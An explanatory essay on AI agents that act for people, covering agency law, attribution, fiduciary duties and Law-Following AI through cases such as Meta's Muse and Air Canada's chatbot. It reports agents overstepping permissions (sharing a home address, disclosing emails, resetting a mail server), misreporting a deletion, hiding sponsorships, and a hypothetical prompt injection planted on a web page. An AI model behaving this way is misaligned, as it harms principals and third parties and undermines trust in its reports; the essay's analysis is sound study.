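# AI agents that act for people: identity, responsibility and cooperation

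## Agents that act for people, and what older ideas assume

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to work towards a given goal with little supervision. It chooses the steps and carries them out with tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment card. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Anyone else who deals with the agent or is affected by its actions is a third party, such as the buyer when an agent sells something for its principal.

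The word "agent" combines two older uses. In law and economics, an agent is someone who acts for somebody else, such as an estate agent or a broker. In computer science, an agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them towards a goal, whether or not the goal is its own. In *Reckoning with AI Agents*, a report on a 2025 Oxford symposium, Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert describe a scale of such systems from thermostats to self-driving cars. They cite an influential 1995 definition by Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, in which an agent acts by itself, communicates with other agents, responds to changes around it and takes the initiative in pursuing its goals. The products that companies now sell as AI agents fit both uses of the word, because they act on someone else's behalf and have a good deal of freedom over how they do it.

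*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, turned the looser definitions into tests. A product had to do most of a task independently, work from a high-level goal through at least three tool uses without step-by-step instructions, be able to change things on a computer, and handle vague requests across related tasks. It also warns that words such as "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand for computation and do not imply human-like intention or consciousness.

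### How an agent works

An ordinary tool needs a command for each action, and an older chatbot answers one question and stops. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, uses email to show how an agent differs from a chatbot. A chatbot helps draft an email, while an agent can in theory receive a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it.

An agent of this kind runs in a loop. Software around the model gives it the goal and a list of tools. The model produces either a message or a request to use a tool, for example to open a web page. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats, without anyone having to type anything, until the model's output marks the task as finished or the software stops to ask the principal for approval.

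An agent's model is the trained network, a very large file of numbers. An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own conversation and task, and a great many instances of one model can run at once. The prompt is the text an instance works from: the developer's standing instructions, the principal's request and whatever the loop has added since. Memory consists of notes that the software keeps outside the model and places in later prompts, so that a new instance can continue where an earlier one stopped. A subagent is an agent that another agent creates or engages to do part of a task. It is often another instance of the same model with a narrower prompt, which may leave out much of what is in the first agent's prompt.

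Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, has most of these parts. According to Meta (2026), it runs on a model named Muse Spark, and each user's copy has its own virtual machine, a sealed-off computer in the cloud that also holds the user's data and logins. Muse stores details that the user mentioned only once, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. A second agent, Sentinel, runs on the same machine and must approve anything that Muse sends to the internet. Sentinel checks Muse's work but does none of it, so it is a guard rather than a subagent. The agent a user thinks of as "my Muse" therefore combines a model that millions of people share with a private store of memories and permissions.

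### What people delegate in late 2026

In *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, a 2025 comment in *Nature*, Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues imagined a near-future assistant given the request "get me a better mobile phone contract". It would compare the offers, authorise the switch, cancel the old contract and arrange the transfer of the cancellation fees from the user's bank account.

By December 2026 people were delegating similar errands to agents. NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) describes a retired man in Houston whose Muse agent saved him about $500 a year by phoning to cancel one subscription and negotiate another down. The agent also found in his inbox that a shop had cut the price of some shirts he had just bought, and it suggested the wording that got him $54.11 back. Meta told NPR that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada created Muse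 agents in the first month and a half, and that shopping is their most common use. According to the web-security firm DataDome, agents' traffic to retailers' websites grew by 47% on Black Friday, compared with 28% for human shoppers. Shoppers still trust agents less at the checkout, and surveys find that most would rather complete the purchase themselves.

The errands do not always go well. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the agent struck a deal, agreed to a pickup and gave the buyer Robb's home address, all without Robb's knowledge. When the buyer arrived late at night, the agent sent him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, also without Robb knowing. Meta had announced that Muse checks with its user before sensitive actions,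 such as sending an email or making a purchase. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) notes that while Meta investigated, it was unclear whether the agent had overstepped its permissions or used ones that Robb had already granted. The buyer had no way to tell which had happened.

### The principal-agent problem

Economists have long studied a general form of this problem. An agent usually knows more than its principal about what it is doing, and may want something else. An estate agent on commission, for example, may prefer a quick sale to a good one, and the seller cannot easily see how hard the estate agent tried. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) returns to Michael Jensen and William Meckling's standard account from 1976. They divided the cost of delegating into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends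 on giving assurances (which they called bonding), and a residual loss, the value lost because the agent's decisions still differ from those the principal would have made. A principal who gives an agent wider powers spends less time on monitoring but risks a larger residual loss.

*Data Governance* argues that the principal-agent problem persists even when the agent is software that earns no commission, for reasons that the classical theory treats as secondary. No principal can write down an objective completely. The agent also draws on sources that the principal never sees, such as a seller's web page, and may act on information that the principal would have rejected. Pay that depends on results, the usual remedy for a wayward manager, does not work on software.

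An experiment by Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), reported in *Et Tu, Brute?*, supports this. They asked 13 models to recommend flights, health insurance and doctoral programmes to 32 invented users. In each comparison, every user made the same request, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago", and every model chose from the same list of 200 options at fixed prices. Only the users' personal information varied. For each model, the researchers compared the average price of its recommendations to wealthy users with the average for users in financial trouble. Eight of the 13 models systematically recommended more expensive options to the wealthy. Claude Opus 4.8 had the widest gap, at $198 on a flight and $284 a month on insurance. Blocking the agents' access to financial details almost closed the gap on flights, but blocking other details, such as employment, sometimes widened the gap on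 insurance.

A gap of this sort does not always harm the user. A rich traveller may well like business class, and Priyanshu and colleagues grant that, where the request is open, the gap alone does not show whether anyone is worse off. The evidence against the agents is that some of them still acted on the wealth they had inferred when the user had told them to find the cheapest option. Nobody had paid these agents to sell expensive seats, and the researchers do not assume that the agents have intentions. For AI agents, then, "may want something else" needs only to mean that the agent's choices depart in a regular way from what the principal asked for. In the textbook case the agent holds back what it knows, but here the principals had handed over private details, and the agents used those details against them.

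The same problem arises within a system of agents, since an agent that engages subagents becomes something like a principal to them. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) gives two reasons why one agent may not see everything the others hold, even though they are all software. Models plausibly hold task-relevant information in internal patterns that nobody can yet read reliably. Monitoring also takes time and money, so most systems will do without some of it even where full inspection is possible. The second reason seems stronger, because better methods for reading models would not remove it.

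Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) point out in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* that companies typically build and manage AI agents. This has no close match in the textbook case, since a human broker is not a company's product. Gabriel and colleagues likewise observe that the developer is always present in the relationship between a user and an AI system, with goals that may not match the user's.

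### Three inherited assumptions

Most ideas about who acted, who is responsible for an act and why strangers can deal with each other were developed with humans in mind. They assume three things.

**A person is one continuous individual.** The tenant who signs a lease in March is the same person who owes the rent in June, with one body and one continuous memory. But many instances of an AI agent can run at once, and its developer can copy its memory, erase it or attach it to a different model.

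**A person is responsible for an act if they knew about it and controlled it.** People blame a driver who saw a red light and drove through it, but tend to excuse one whose brakes failed without warning. Robb fits neither case well, because he chose to put an agent in charge of the sale but did not know that it had invited anyone to his house.

**Partners cooperate because they can recognise and sanction each other.** A landlord who lies to tenants gets a bad reputation, and a buyer who does not pay cannot find a seller next time. Both penalties depend on people knowing whom they dealt with. Most of the products that Staufer and colleagues examined do not tell users or third parties by default that they are AI.

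None of these three assumptions always holds, even among people. A company has no body, an employer can answer for what an employee did out of sight, and travellers buy from shops they will never visit again. But these arrangements still depend indirectly on individuals. A company acts through directors and staff whom others can name, question, dismiss or sue, and it is doubtful that anyone could do any of these things to an AI instance that ends with its task. People disagree about whether this makes AI agents different in kind from a large company with little institutional memory, or only in degree.

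Gabriel and colleagues call for a new ethics in response to such agents, and most of their proposals are practical. They want developers to test agents under realistic conditions and over long periods, to build in permissions and limits as abilities grow, and to work with policymakers on standards, incident reports and perhaps regulatory agents that monitor other agents. They also say an agent should serve its user's long-term good and not merely please the user. As a starting point for oversight, they suggest that an agent should do nothing that would be illegal for its user to do. This rule is sensible, but it depends on the second assumption. Some acts, such as fraud, are unlawful only if the person knows certain facts, and the rule does not settle whose knowledge counts when the user knew nothing and the agent is a program.

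### The flat: an invented example

In an invented case, Mara wants to sublet her flat and has an AI agent handle it, with permission to accept 1,500 euros or more. Tomas is looking for a flat, and his agent may pay up to 1,700 euros. Both agents run on the same model, which is plausible because nearly all the products in Staufer and colleagues' index relied on only three families of models. Mara's agent uses three subagents, and one of them falsely says that the flat is open to pets. The deal closes at 1,600 euros.

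The price alone gives neither side much reason to object. Any figure from 1,500 to 1,700 euros respects both limits, and at 1,600 Mara and Tomas each do 100 euros better than their limit. But if pets matter to Tomas, he has agreed to pay for a flat that differs in an important way from the one described to him. The example leaves open why the subagent made the false statement, because several of the answers may depend on the reason.

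Komaitis and Chowdhury propose asking of any agent on whose behalf it acts, who authorised it, and what exactly it may do. For Mara's agent the example gives a clear reply about the rent and none about pets. That leaves a good deal to settle:

- Does the statement about pets bind Mara, although she did not make it?
- How far must her agent put her interests first, and what does it owe to Tomas?
- Could the agent count as a part of Mara, or as a copy of her?
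- Who made the statement: the subagent, the agent that engaged it, or the model that also runs on Tomas's side?
- If nobody knew that the statement was false, does anybody deserve blame for it?
- Would Mara have said the same thing to Tomas's face?
- Who pays if Tomas has to move out again?
- How would Tomas recognise the same agent next time, and what could he do to it?
- Did two parties bargain their way to 1,600 euros, or did two instances of one model merely settle on the middle?

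## When an agent's act counts as its principal's

Attribution means treating one party's act as the act of another. When a letting agent signs a contract for a landlord, the landlord must keep the promises in it. For Mara, attribution determines whether the 1,600-euro deal counts as hers, regardless of whether it is a good one.

### Authors, actors and bridges

Thomas Hobbes set out a theory of attribution in *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651). He took his terms from the theatre. An actor speaks or acts in someone else's name, and the author is the person who owns those words and actions, much as people own goods. Authority is the right to do an act, and an author can lend it to an actor by giving a commission. An agreement the actor makes binds the author as if the author had made it, but only if it falls within the commission. Anyone who deals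 with an actor without knowing the commission therefore does so "at his own peril". If the actor only pretended to have authority, the agreement binds the actor instead.

Hobbes thought an actor could represent almost anything, including a church, a hospital or a bridge. An overseer can make agreements for a bridge's upkeep, but the bridge cannot be an author, because it cannot authorise anybody. The overseer's authority must come from the bridge's owners or governors, and the arrangement works only where there is a state to uphold it.

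On Hobbes's account, the party represented need not have a mind. With an AI agent, the author, Mara, is an ordinary person, and the actor is a program. Most of Hobbes's scheme still works, because the commission comes from her. But his remedy for pretended authority, which is to hold the actor responsible, fails. If a program acts on authority that nobody gave it, the program cannot owe Tomas anything.

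The political theorist Hanna Pitkin objected to the scheme on other grounds. In *Hobbes's Concept of Representation—I* (1964), she called it "temptingly plausible" but "peculiarly wrong". In a companion article, *Hobbes's Concept of Representation—II*, she described it as one-sided, because the representative acts freely while the represented person is bound and responsible. Her 1967 book, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarises, distinguishes representation as authorisation from representation as acting for someone. Authorisation determines only whether a representative holds the position legitimately. Acting for someone means serving their interests while staying responsive to their wishes, so that they would not normally object to what the representative does in their name.

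An agent can have authority without serving its principal well, and it can also serve her well without authority. If Mara's agent accepted a rent of 1,500 euros from someone plainly willing to pay 1,700, it would be acting with her authority but serving her badly. If she had asked only for a list of candidates and the agent signed up an ideal tenant at 1,700, it would be serving her well but acting without authority. The law mostly uses authority to decide whether an agent's act counts as its principal's, and deals with poor service separately, through the duty of loyalty.

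### Three routes to attribution in agency law

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) is the standard American summary of agency law. Courts often follow it, although it is not a statute. It defines agency as a relationship of trust that arises when one person (the principal) shows assent to another (the agent) acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents.

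An agent has **actual authority** to do something when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the agent to do it. This covers more than the principal's explicit words. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine an assistant whose boss says at 3 p.m. that an urgent document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant chooses a $150 courier, although others charge $100 and $75. The boss stressed the urgency and never mentioned cost, so the assistant probably had authority to spend the $150.

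**Apparent authority** depends on what the third party reasonably believes, whereas actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes (Open Casebook, *Apparent Authority*, 2025). The third party's belief must also be traceable to the principal's own conduct, so an agent's assurance that it has authority does not count, however convincing it is.

Deborah DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), in which Albert Arillotta emailed a railway company about buying old railcars for scrap. He took the railcars away, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express, which did not employ Arillotta but had given him an email address at its domain. The court found for Recovery Express because the address showed some connection with the company but not authority to buy railcars. Otherwise, a night watchman with an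 email account could bind the firm as fully as its president.

In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), Edison's company used an agent to engage singers for recitals that compared their live voices with its recordings. The company told the agent to make their pay depend on each recital's revenue, but the agent promised fees with no conditions. The court held the company to this promise because unconditional fees were normal in the trade and the singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual limit on the agent's authority.

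A principal can also accept an unauthorised act afterwards, which is called **ratification**. DeMott's *Ratification* defines it as the principal's one-sided expression of assent to be bound by the act. The principal is then bound as if the agent had held actual authority from the start.

### Does agency law cover AI agents?

The case for applying these rules to AI agents rests on four premises:

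1. The principal consents to the agent acting for them.
2. The agent consents to act.
3. The principal has the right to control the agent.
4. Third parties can rely on the agent's authority.

If all four hold, an AI agent's authorised acts are its principal's acts, and the existing rules can handle the rest.

The principal's consent is the easiest to establish. Anyone who could validly make a deal in person can authorise someone else to make it. But it is sometimes unclear who the principal is. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper, gives the example of a traveller who asks Alaska Airlines' own AI agent for a flight under $300. The traveller is at best a third party, however helpful the agent is. Mara's case is simpler because she chose the agent and gave it the job.

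Under current law, the argument fails on the requirement that the agent consent. DeMott, the Restatement's Reporter (its lead drafter), explains that only a person can be a principal or an agent. "Person" includes companies and governments, but not programs, which can't hold rights or owe obligations. The Restatement's official commentary takes the same view of programs, though it describes only the present position. In 2001, the law professor Anthony Bellia had given a related reason, that bots follow their programming without exercising judgment.

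Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, replies that such descriptions are out of date, since current systems can withhold information and deceive people. Kolt is right about the behaviour, but it does not supply the missing consent, because exercising judgment is different from taking on an obligation. If a human assistant said "I'll take care of it", the words would count as assent, but nobody can hold an AI agent to the same reply.

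How much this matters depends on what consent is needed for. Consent helps to explain why a human agent owes duties to the principal, but it does much less to explain why Tomas may hold Mara to a deal, because that depends on what Mara did. The American Law Institute defines apparent authority as a power held by "an agent or other actor", so the actor need not have agreed to anything. An article in *Communications of the ACM* goes further and argues that the law should recognise sophisticated programs as legal agents, to protect the people who use them and deal with them. That raises the question of legal personhood, because it would give programs a legal standing they now lack, but protecting these people may not require it.

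Control is a matter of degree. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), the court found no agency relationship between a website's operator and a sponsor that had given the operator $8,000 but had no right to decide what the operator published. But a right of control need not be perfect. Kolt quotes the Restatement's remark that no agent is "an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands".

In some respects an AI agent is easier to control than a broker. Desai and Riedl point out that an agent can't buy anything without the cooperation of the seller's software, and that developers can require it to report to its principal and leave it little room to disobey. But the user is only one of several parties who control it. *Agents Aren't Agents* lists the company that trains the model, the one that hosts it and the developer who builds the product, and notes that a developer's instructions can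 override the user's. It concludes that only the service provider could plausibly be the legal agent. Mara would then have a legal agent that can consent and pay, although the paper also warns that providers use their terms of service to narrow what users can claim. Mara has good control over the rent, since software can block any deal under 1,500 euros, but much less over what a subagent tells Tomas about pets.

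As a third party, Tomas can rely on apparent authority only if Mara's conduct gave him grounds to. A listing in her name that invites offers through the agent would probably be enough, while a message from an unknown account whose sender claims to act for her would not. The buyer who dealt with Matt Robb's Muse agent had fairly good grounds, because the messages came from Robb's own account and Robb had put the agent in charge of the sale.

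A third party can also usually hold a human agent personally to the contract if the agent conceals that they have a principal or does not say who the principal is. Desai and Riedl explain that this gives human agents a reason to disclose whom they act for. A program has no money to lose, so it has no such reason. The two think technology can partly make up for this, because online systems can require proof of identity and authority before a deal goes through. For instance, a letting platform could store Mara's minimum and refuse any lower deal without showing Tomas the figure.

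Both replies to the consent problem therefore use agency law as a guide and do not apply it directly. Kolt uses it to identify problems with AI agents, such as hidden information and open-ended discretion, and argues that the usual remedies may fail against systems that work at great speed and scale. Desai and Riedl treat the law as a specification for engineers, a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet. They also criticise Kolt for concentrating on harm to principals and neglecting third parties. This seems fair, since protecting people like Tomas is half the purpose of the rules on authority. But a specification for engineers does not give courts a rule for deals that have gone wrong.

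### The rival rule: software as its user's tool

Courts and legislatures could apply a simpler rule, which treats whatever a program produces as coming from the person using it. DeMott compares the program to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. If it malfunctions in a way nobody foresaw, the user is in the same position as with any other faulty machine. An employer, by contrast, may escape liability for wrongs an employee commits while on a private errand.

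The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every state has enacted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that initiates or answers transactions without a person reviewing each step. Its official commentary calls such a program a machine and the tool of its user. Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing or read the terms, and neither program has to consent.

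The drafters had in mind programs that responded within the limits of their programming. Desai and Riedl observe that older software agents had a finite set of possible responses, at least in principle, whereas an agent built on a language model can produce almost any sentence. Such an agent can make up a claim about pets, which a typewriter cannot do, and this weakens the comparison between them. But the rule has a better justification than that comparison. Mara, unlike Tomas, chose to use the agent, stands to gain from it and can limit what it may do.

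In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that has no force until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the Model Law attributes what an automated system does to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. This exception brings the tool rule close to apparent authority, which also denies protection to a third party who should have seen that something was wrong.

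### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) tested attribution on a system much less capable than today's agents. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him that a passenger could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount afterwards. Another page on the airline's website ruled this out, and the airline refused him the discount. Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes.

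As Desai and Riedl recount, Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives". The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot. Moffatt won about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

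The airline's argument was weak even on its own terms, since a company is generally responsible for what its staff say on its behalf. The decision is also narrow. The tribunal's rulings do not bind other courts, and it found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. It did not have to decide whether a chatbot can make a contract. Air Canada was also a large company that had put its own system in front of customers, whereas Mara is a consumer using somebody else's product. The case is good support for the view that the chatbot's words were the airline's words, but weaker support for the view that every user should be held as strictly responsible for an agent.

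### Mara's deal under each rule

A court in a country that uses the euro would apply its own law to Mara's flat, but the American and UN rules are definite enough to test on her case. At a rent of 1,600 euros, she is bound under both, even though she never read the terms. The rent is above her minimum, so a human agent in the same position would have had actual authority, and under the tool rule she made the deal herself using a machine. The result could change if the law requires the principal to sign a document giving the agent authority, because the American Law Institute's rules do not normally bind a principal who has not signed one.

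The statement about pets also counts as Mara's. This follows directly from the tool rule, and Moffatt's case supports it. Agency law, applied by analogy, supports it too, because although Mara never authorised a false statement, anyone dealing with a letting agent would expect it to describe the flat. It makes little difference to Tomas that a subagent wrote the sentence. Under the Restatement, an agent who properly appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does, but that is an internal matter for Mara's side. Mara is therefore bound by the deal, while Tomas may be able to withdraw from it, since contract law often releases someone who agreed because of an important false statement.

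**The agent misreads Mara's instruction.** Suppose Mara meant 1,500 euros excluding bills, but wrote only "1,500 or more". Her agent agrees to 1,600 including bills, which come to 180 and leave her with 1,420. Actual authority depends on how an agent could reasonably understand the instruction, so an ambiguous instruction can bind the principal to a meaning she did not intend. A program may have no beliefs to assess, but a court could ask how a sensible person would have read Mara's words. Even if the agent's reading was unreasonable, she would probably be bound through apparent authority, because Tomas had no way to know about the mistake. The tool rule and the UNCITRAL text lead to the same result.

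**The agent exceeds a limit.** Suppose the agent accepts 1,400 euros despite Mara's minimum. Hobbes would say she is not bound, because the deal lies outside the agent's commission and Tomas took the risk of not checking it. Under modern agency law, she probably would be bound. If she put the agent in charge of negotiating and 1,400 is a believable rent, Tomas can reasonably believe the agent had authority to accept it, since he, like Edison's singers, knew nothing of the private limit. But if her listing said that she would accept nothing under 1,500, that belief would be unreasonable and the deal would not bind her.

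The tool rule holds her to the rent of 1,400 euros more directly, since a tool has no authority that it could exceed. If the agreed rent were 14 euros, Tomas could not rely on it under the UNCITRAL text, because he should have realised that she did not expect it. Ordinary contract law also often refuses to let one side exploit an obvious mistake.

Mara's real disadvantage at 1,400 euros a month is that she cannot recover the extra 100 euros from anyone, because her AI agent cannot pay it. By contrast, *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a human agent who spends $150 despite a $100 limit and has to pay the extra $50.

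Mara may still want to keep the deal if it does not bind her and she likes Tomas. She could ratify it if a human agent had made it, but it is uncertain whether ratification applies to software. The American Law Institute reports an appeal court ruling that companies sued over an unauthorised text-message advertisement could not ratify the sender's act, because the sender was not their agent in the required sense. If a program cannot be an agent, there may be nothing for Mara to ratify. She could make a new agreement with Tomas at 1,400, but it would run from the day they made it rather than the original date.

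**A hostile message manipulates the agent.** A language model may follow instructions in text it reads, even when the text comes from a stranger. Suppose such a message leads Mara's agent to accept a rent of 1,300 euros. If Tomas wrote it, he cannot hold her to the deal under any of these rules, since he knew she had not agreed to that rent. If his agent wrote it without his knowledge, the tool rule should still protect her. That rule treats an agent's acts as its principal's, so the trick counts as Tomas's own and he should not profit from it.

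The case is harder if an attacker unconnected with Tomas plants the message on a web page that Mara's agent consults about local rents. Tomas is innocent, and 1,300 euros may not look suspicious to him. Under the tool rule, the manipulation is one more malfunction, so Mara is bound. She is probably bound under apparent authority too, because she put the agent in a position to make the deal. She would have a better defence if the attacker had taken over an account she never used for letting, since nothing she did would have led Tomas to believe the offer was hers. Even then, under the Restatement, someone who carelessly causes a false impression of agency, or knows of it and takes no reasonable steps to correct it, is liable to people who relied on it. If Mara learned that someone was offering her flat in her name and did nothing, she could owe Tomas for what he lost by relying on the offer.

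## Whom the agent must serve

Attribution determines which acts Mara has to answer for, but not how well the agent must serve her. For human agents, the law sets that standard through fiduciary duties, the duties of someone in a position of trust.

### What the duties do for human agents

The **duty of loyalty** requires an agent to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. Under the Restatement, an agent may not take secret commissions or use the principal's private information for other purposes, and may serve two principals only if both give informed consent. The **duty of care** requires the care, competence and diligence that agents normally show in similar work. A well-meaning agent may still breach this duty, for example a letting agent who tries to check a tenant's references but rings the wrong number. Agents must also tell the principal what the principal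 would want to know, and follow lawful instructions.

These duties let a principal trust an agent without watching them all the time. The seller of a house cannot listen to every call the estate agent makes, but an estate agent who takes a bribe from a buyer may lose their job and may have to give up the money and compensate the seller. Cheong, Hua and colleagues observe in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that the law thus uses agents' self-interest to enforce their loyalty. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, the duties reduce the cost of monitoring.

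### What the duties assume about an agent

A duty sets a standard for judging conduct and gives the agent a reason to meet it. Software can meet or miss a standard, but it has no income, reputation or freedom to lose, so the threat of liability gives it no reason to comply. Cheong and colleagues conclude that for an AI agent each duty becomes a design specification, which the provider or the principal must work out in advance. A duty can still make sense in this form, as long as some person or company has a reason to meet the specification.

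Each duty also requires certain abilities. To be loyal, an agent must be able to tell its principal from everyone else. To keep its principal informed, it needs an accurate record of what it has done. Care requires an accepted standard of competent work and an agent that consistently meets it. For lawyers and surgeons, that standard comes from licensing, court cases and insurers. To be obedient, an agent must be able to carry out clear instructions and recognise unlawful ones.

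Cheong and colleagues argue that current AI agents fall short on every duty. They took the duties from American law, worked out what each one presupposes, and compared this with other researchers' tests and case reports rather than running experiments. Several of the cases come from Natalie Shapira and colleagues' *Agents of Chaos* (2026). One agent disclosed 124 emails, including bank details and medical records, to someone other than its owner who said the matter was urgent. Another assured a researcher that it had deleted some names, but it had removed them only from its stored memory, and they were still in the text of the current conversation. A third reset a whole mail server to delete one email.

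Such cases show that the failures happen, but not how often. Stephan Rabanser and colleagues (2026) provide firmer evidence on care. They tested 14 leading agents and found that, over 18 months, reliability had not improved as much as accuracy. An agent that could solve a task often failed when it tried again. Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that findings like these may look different within a year. Better engineering could fix many of the failures, and professional standards for AI agents could develop as they did for surgeons. But fixing mistakes would not ensure loyalty, because an agent that never made one could still be serving someone other than the person it acts for.

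### More than two parties

Agency law treats even a long chain of human agents as a series of pairs, each with one principal and one agent. An AI agent does not fit this pattern, because the companies that train and build it share control with the user who instructs it. Training has a deeper effect than an employer's orders, because it shapes how the agent interprets every instruction. Strangers can also influence the agent through the text it reads. Other people, such as Tomas or Mara's neighbours, give the agent no instructions but are affected by what it does.

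Divided loyalty is sometimes acceptable. Cheong and colleagues accept that an agent would be more loyal if it set aside its provider's safety rules to please its user, but that it could also be dangerous. A rule against helping with burglary and a commission from a headphone maker both put something ahead of the user's wishes, but the rule protects other people, while the commission only enriches the provider. To judge a conflict, one has to ask whose interest competes with the user's and whether the user knows about it.

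### A shopping agent whose provider earns commission

Suppose a user asks an agent for good headphones, and two pairs suit equally well. One costs 80 euros and earns the agent's provider no commission, while the other costs 95 euros and earns it 10%. If the agent recommends the more expensive pair, the user loses 15 euros and the provider gains 9.50 euros. A human agent who secretly earned that commission could have to hand it over and compensate the client as well. But the AI agent has gained nothing to hand over, and the provider may not legally count as the user's agent.

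Addison Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on conflicts of this kind. Cheong and colleagues report that most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship, and promoted payday loans when their standing instructions told them to. The models did this without lying outright, by leaving out some information and framing the rest to suit the sponsor. The test measured how readily models favour a sponsor, but not how many companies ask them to.

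Desai and Riedl trace part of the problem to computer science, which has no equivalent of the duty of loyalty or the rules on conflicts of interest. A standard textbook defines a rational agent as one that chooses the action expected to score highest on its "performance measure", but doesn't specify whose interests the measure should reflect. Desai and Riedl want developers to make loyalty part of alignment, the work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. That could help with unintended bias, such as when some agents recommended more expensive flights to wealthy users. It would help less where the provider wants the commission, because the provider also controls the training.

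Cheong and colleagues suggest that companies should at least state plainly that their agents are not fiduciaries, much as financial advisers disclose whether they are fiduciaries or brokers. This would be better than secrecy, but a user who takes such a notice seriously has to go back to comparing prices, work that a loyal agent would have saved.

### One model for both Mara and Tomas

The rule on serving two principals exists for cases much like Mara's. Between 1,500 and 1,700 euros, any gain for her is an equal loss for Tomas. A human letting agent who knew both limits could not bargain hard for either without using what the other had said in confidence. The agent could act for both only if Mara and Tomas knew about the conflict and agreed to it.

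Mara's and Tomas's agents run on the same model, but they are separate instances with separate prompts. Neither needs access to the other side's limit, whereas a human bargaining for both sides would know both limits and be compromised by that. The agents are more like two brokers at one firm, each with their own client. Sharing a model therefore doesn't seem enough to create a conflict of interest by itself.

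The provider could still create a conflict of interest. It might store both users' limits where either agent can search them, or earn a fee on each completed deal and train its agents to close quickly. It might also give better service to whichever customer has the more expensive subscription. Mara and Tomas have no practical way to check for any of this.

A rule that required consent whenever both sides used the same model would cover a large share of deals between agents, because few model families are in wide use, so people would probably learn to click through the notice. It would be more useful to require consent when the two agents share private data or when their provider profits from the outcome.

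### An instruction to deceive

Suppose Mara knows that her building bans pets and tells her agent to say it allows them. A human agent would have to refuse, because the duty of obedience covers only lawful instructions. An agent who lied anyway would be personally liable to Tomas, even though Mara ordered it. Loyalty does require the agent to keep her 1,500-euro minimum secret, but that doesn't involve making a false statement.

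An AI agent faces no personal liability, so whether it refuses depends on how its developer trained it. This training is incomplete. Cheong and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers bypassed models' safeguards at fairly low cost.

### The case for Law-Following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law should require developers to build law-following agents, which serve their principals loyally but refuse to break the law for them. The paper contrasts these with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would do their principal more harm than good. A henchman could be a better accomplice than any human. It would not testify against its principal in return for a lighter sentence, its memory could be erasable, and it might hide its crimes even from the principal, who could then truthfully deny knowing of them.

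The proposal would place legal duties directly on AI agents without making them legal persons. A legal person has both rights and duties, but the law can separate the two. It protects small children, for example, while demanding very little of them. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest the reverse, a "legal actor" that has duties but need not have any rights. An entity qualifies if it can reason about the law and adjust its behaviour accordingly. They write that nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could tell that a murder was coming and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. They acknowledge that the main historical example of duties without rights is slavery, which they reject as a model, and that societies may find it hard to withhold rights from AI agents indefinitely.

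O'Keefe and colleagues use the example of an AI prison warden to show what such duties might add. The warden forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. A prisoner could sue a human warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state would probably pay. But the prisoner would get nothing in this case, because the statute allows claims only against a "person", the medical staff did not know that the note was false, and some states are themselves immune from being sued. O'Keefe and colleagues would keep an agent out of such a post unless tests had shown that it follows the law. Because prevention can fail, they also suggest that Congress could let victims sue the federal government over lawless agents under its control.

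O'Keefe and colleagues suggest inferring an agent's intent from its instructions, written reasoning or internal workings when a law depends on what someone knew or intended. They think the agent's knowledge or intent may not matter for some offences. For example, an agent would comply with a law against deceptive business practices if it never made a false or misleading statement to obtain someone's property. By that test, the sentence about pets was a breach even if nothing in Mara's system registered that it was false.

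The argument also draws on the law of agency, as *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) points out. Agency law could assume that human agents would obey the law because they were personally liable for breaking it. Software agents have to be designed to obey it, and O'Keefe and colleagues admit that current training methods give no strong guarantee that they will. They therefore want agents tested before deployment in high-stakes roles. They think the case is strongest for agents that exercise government power, and they are unsure what the law should require of private ones, such as Mara's.

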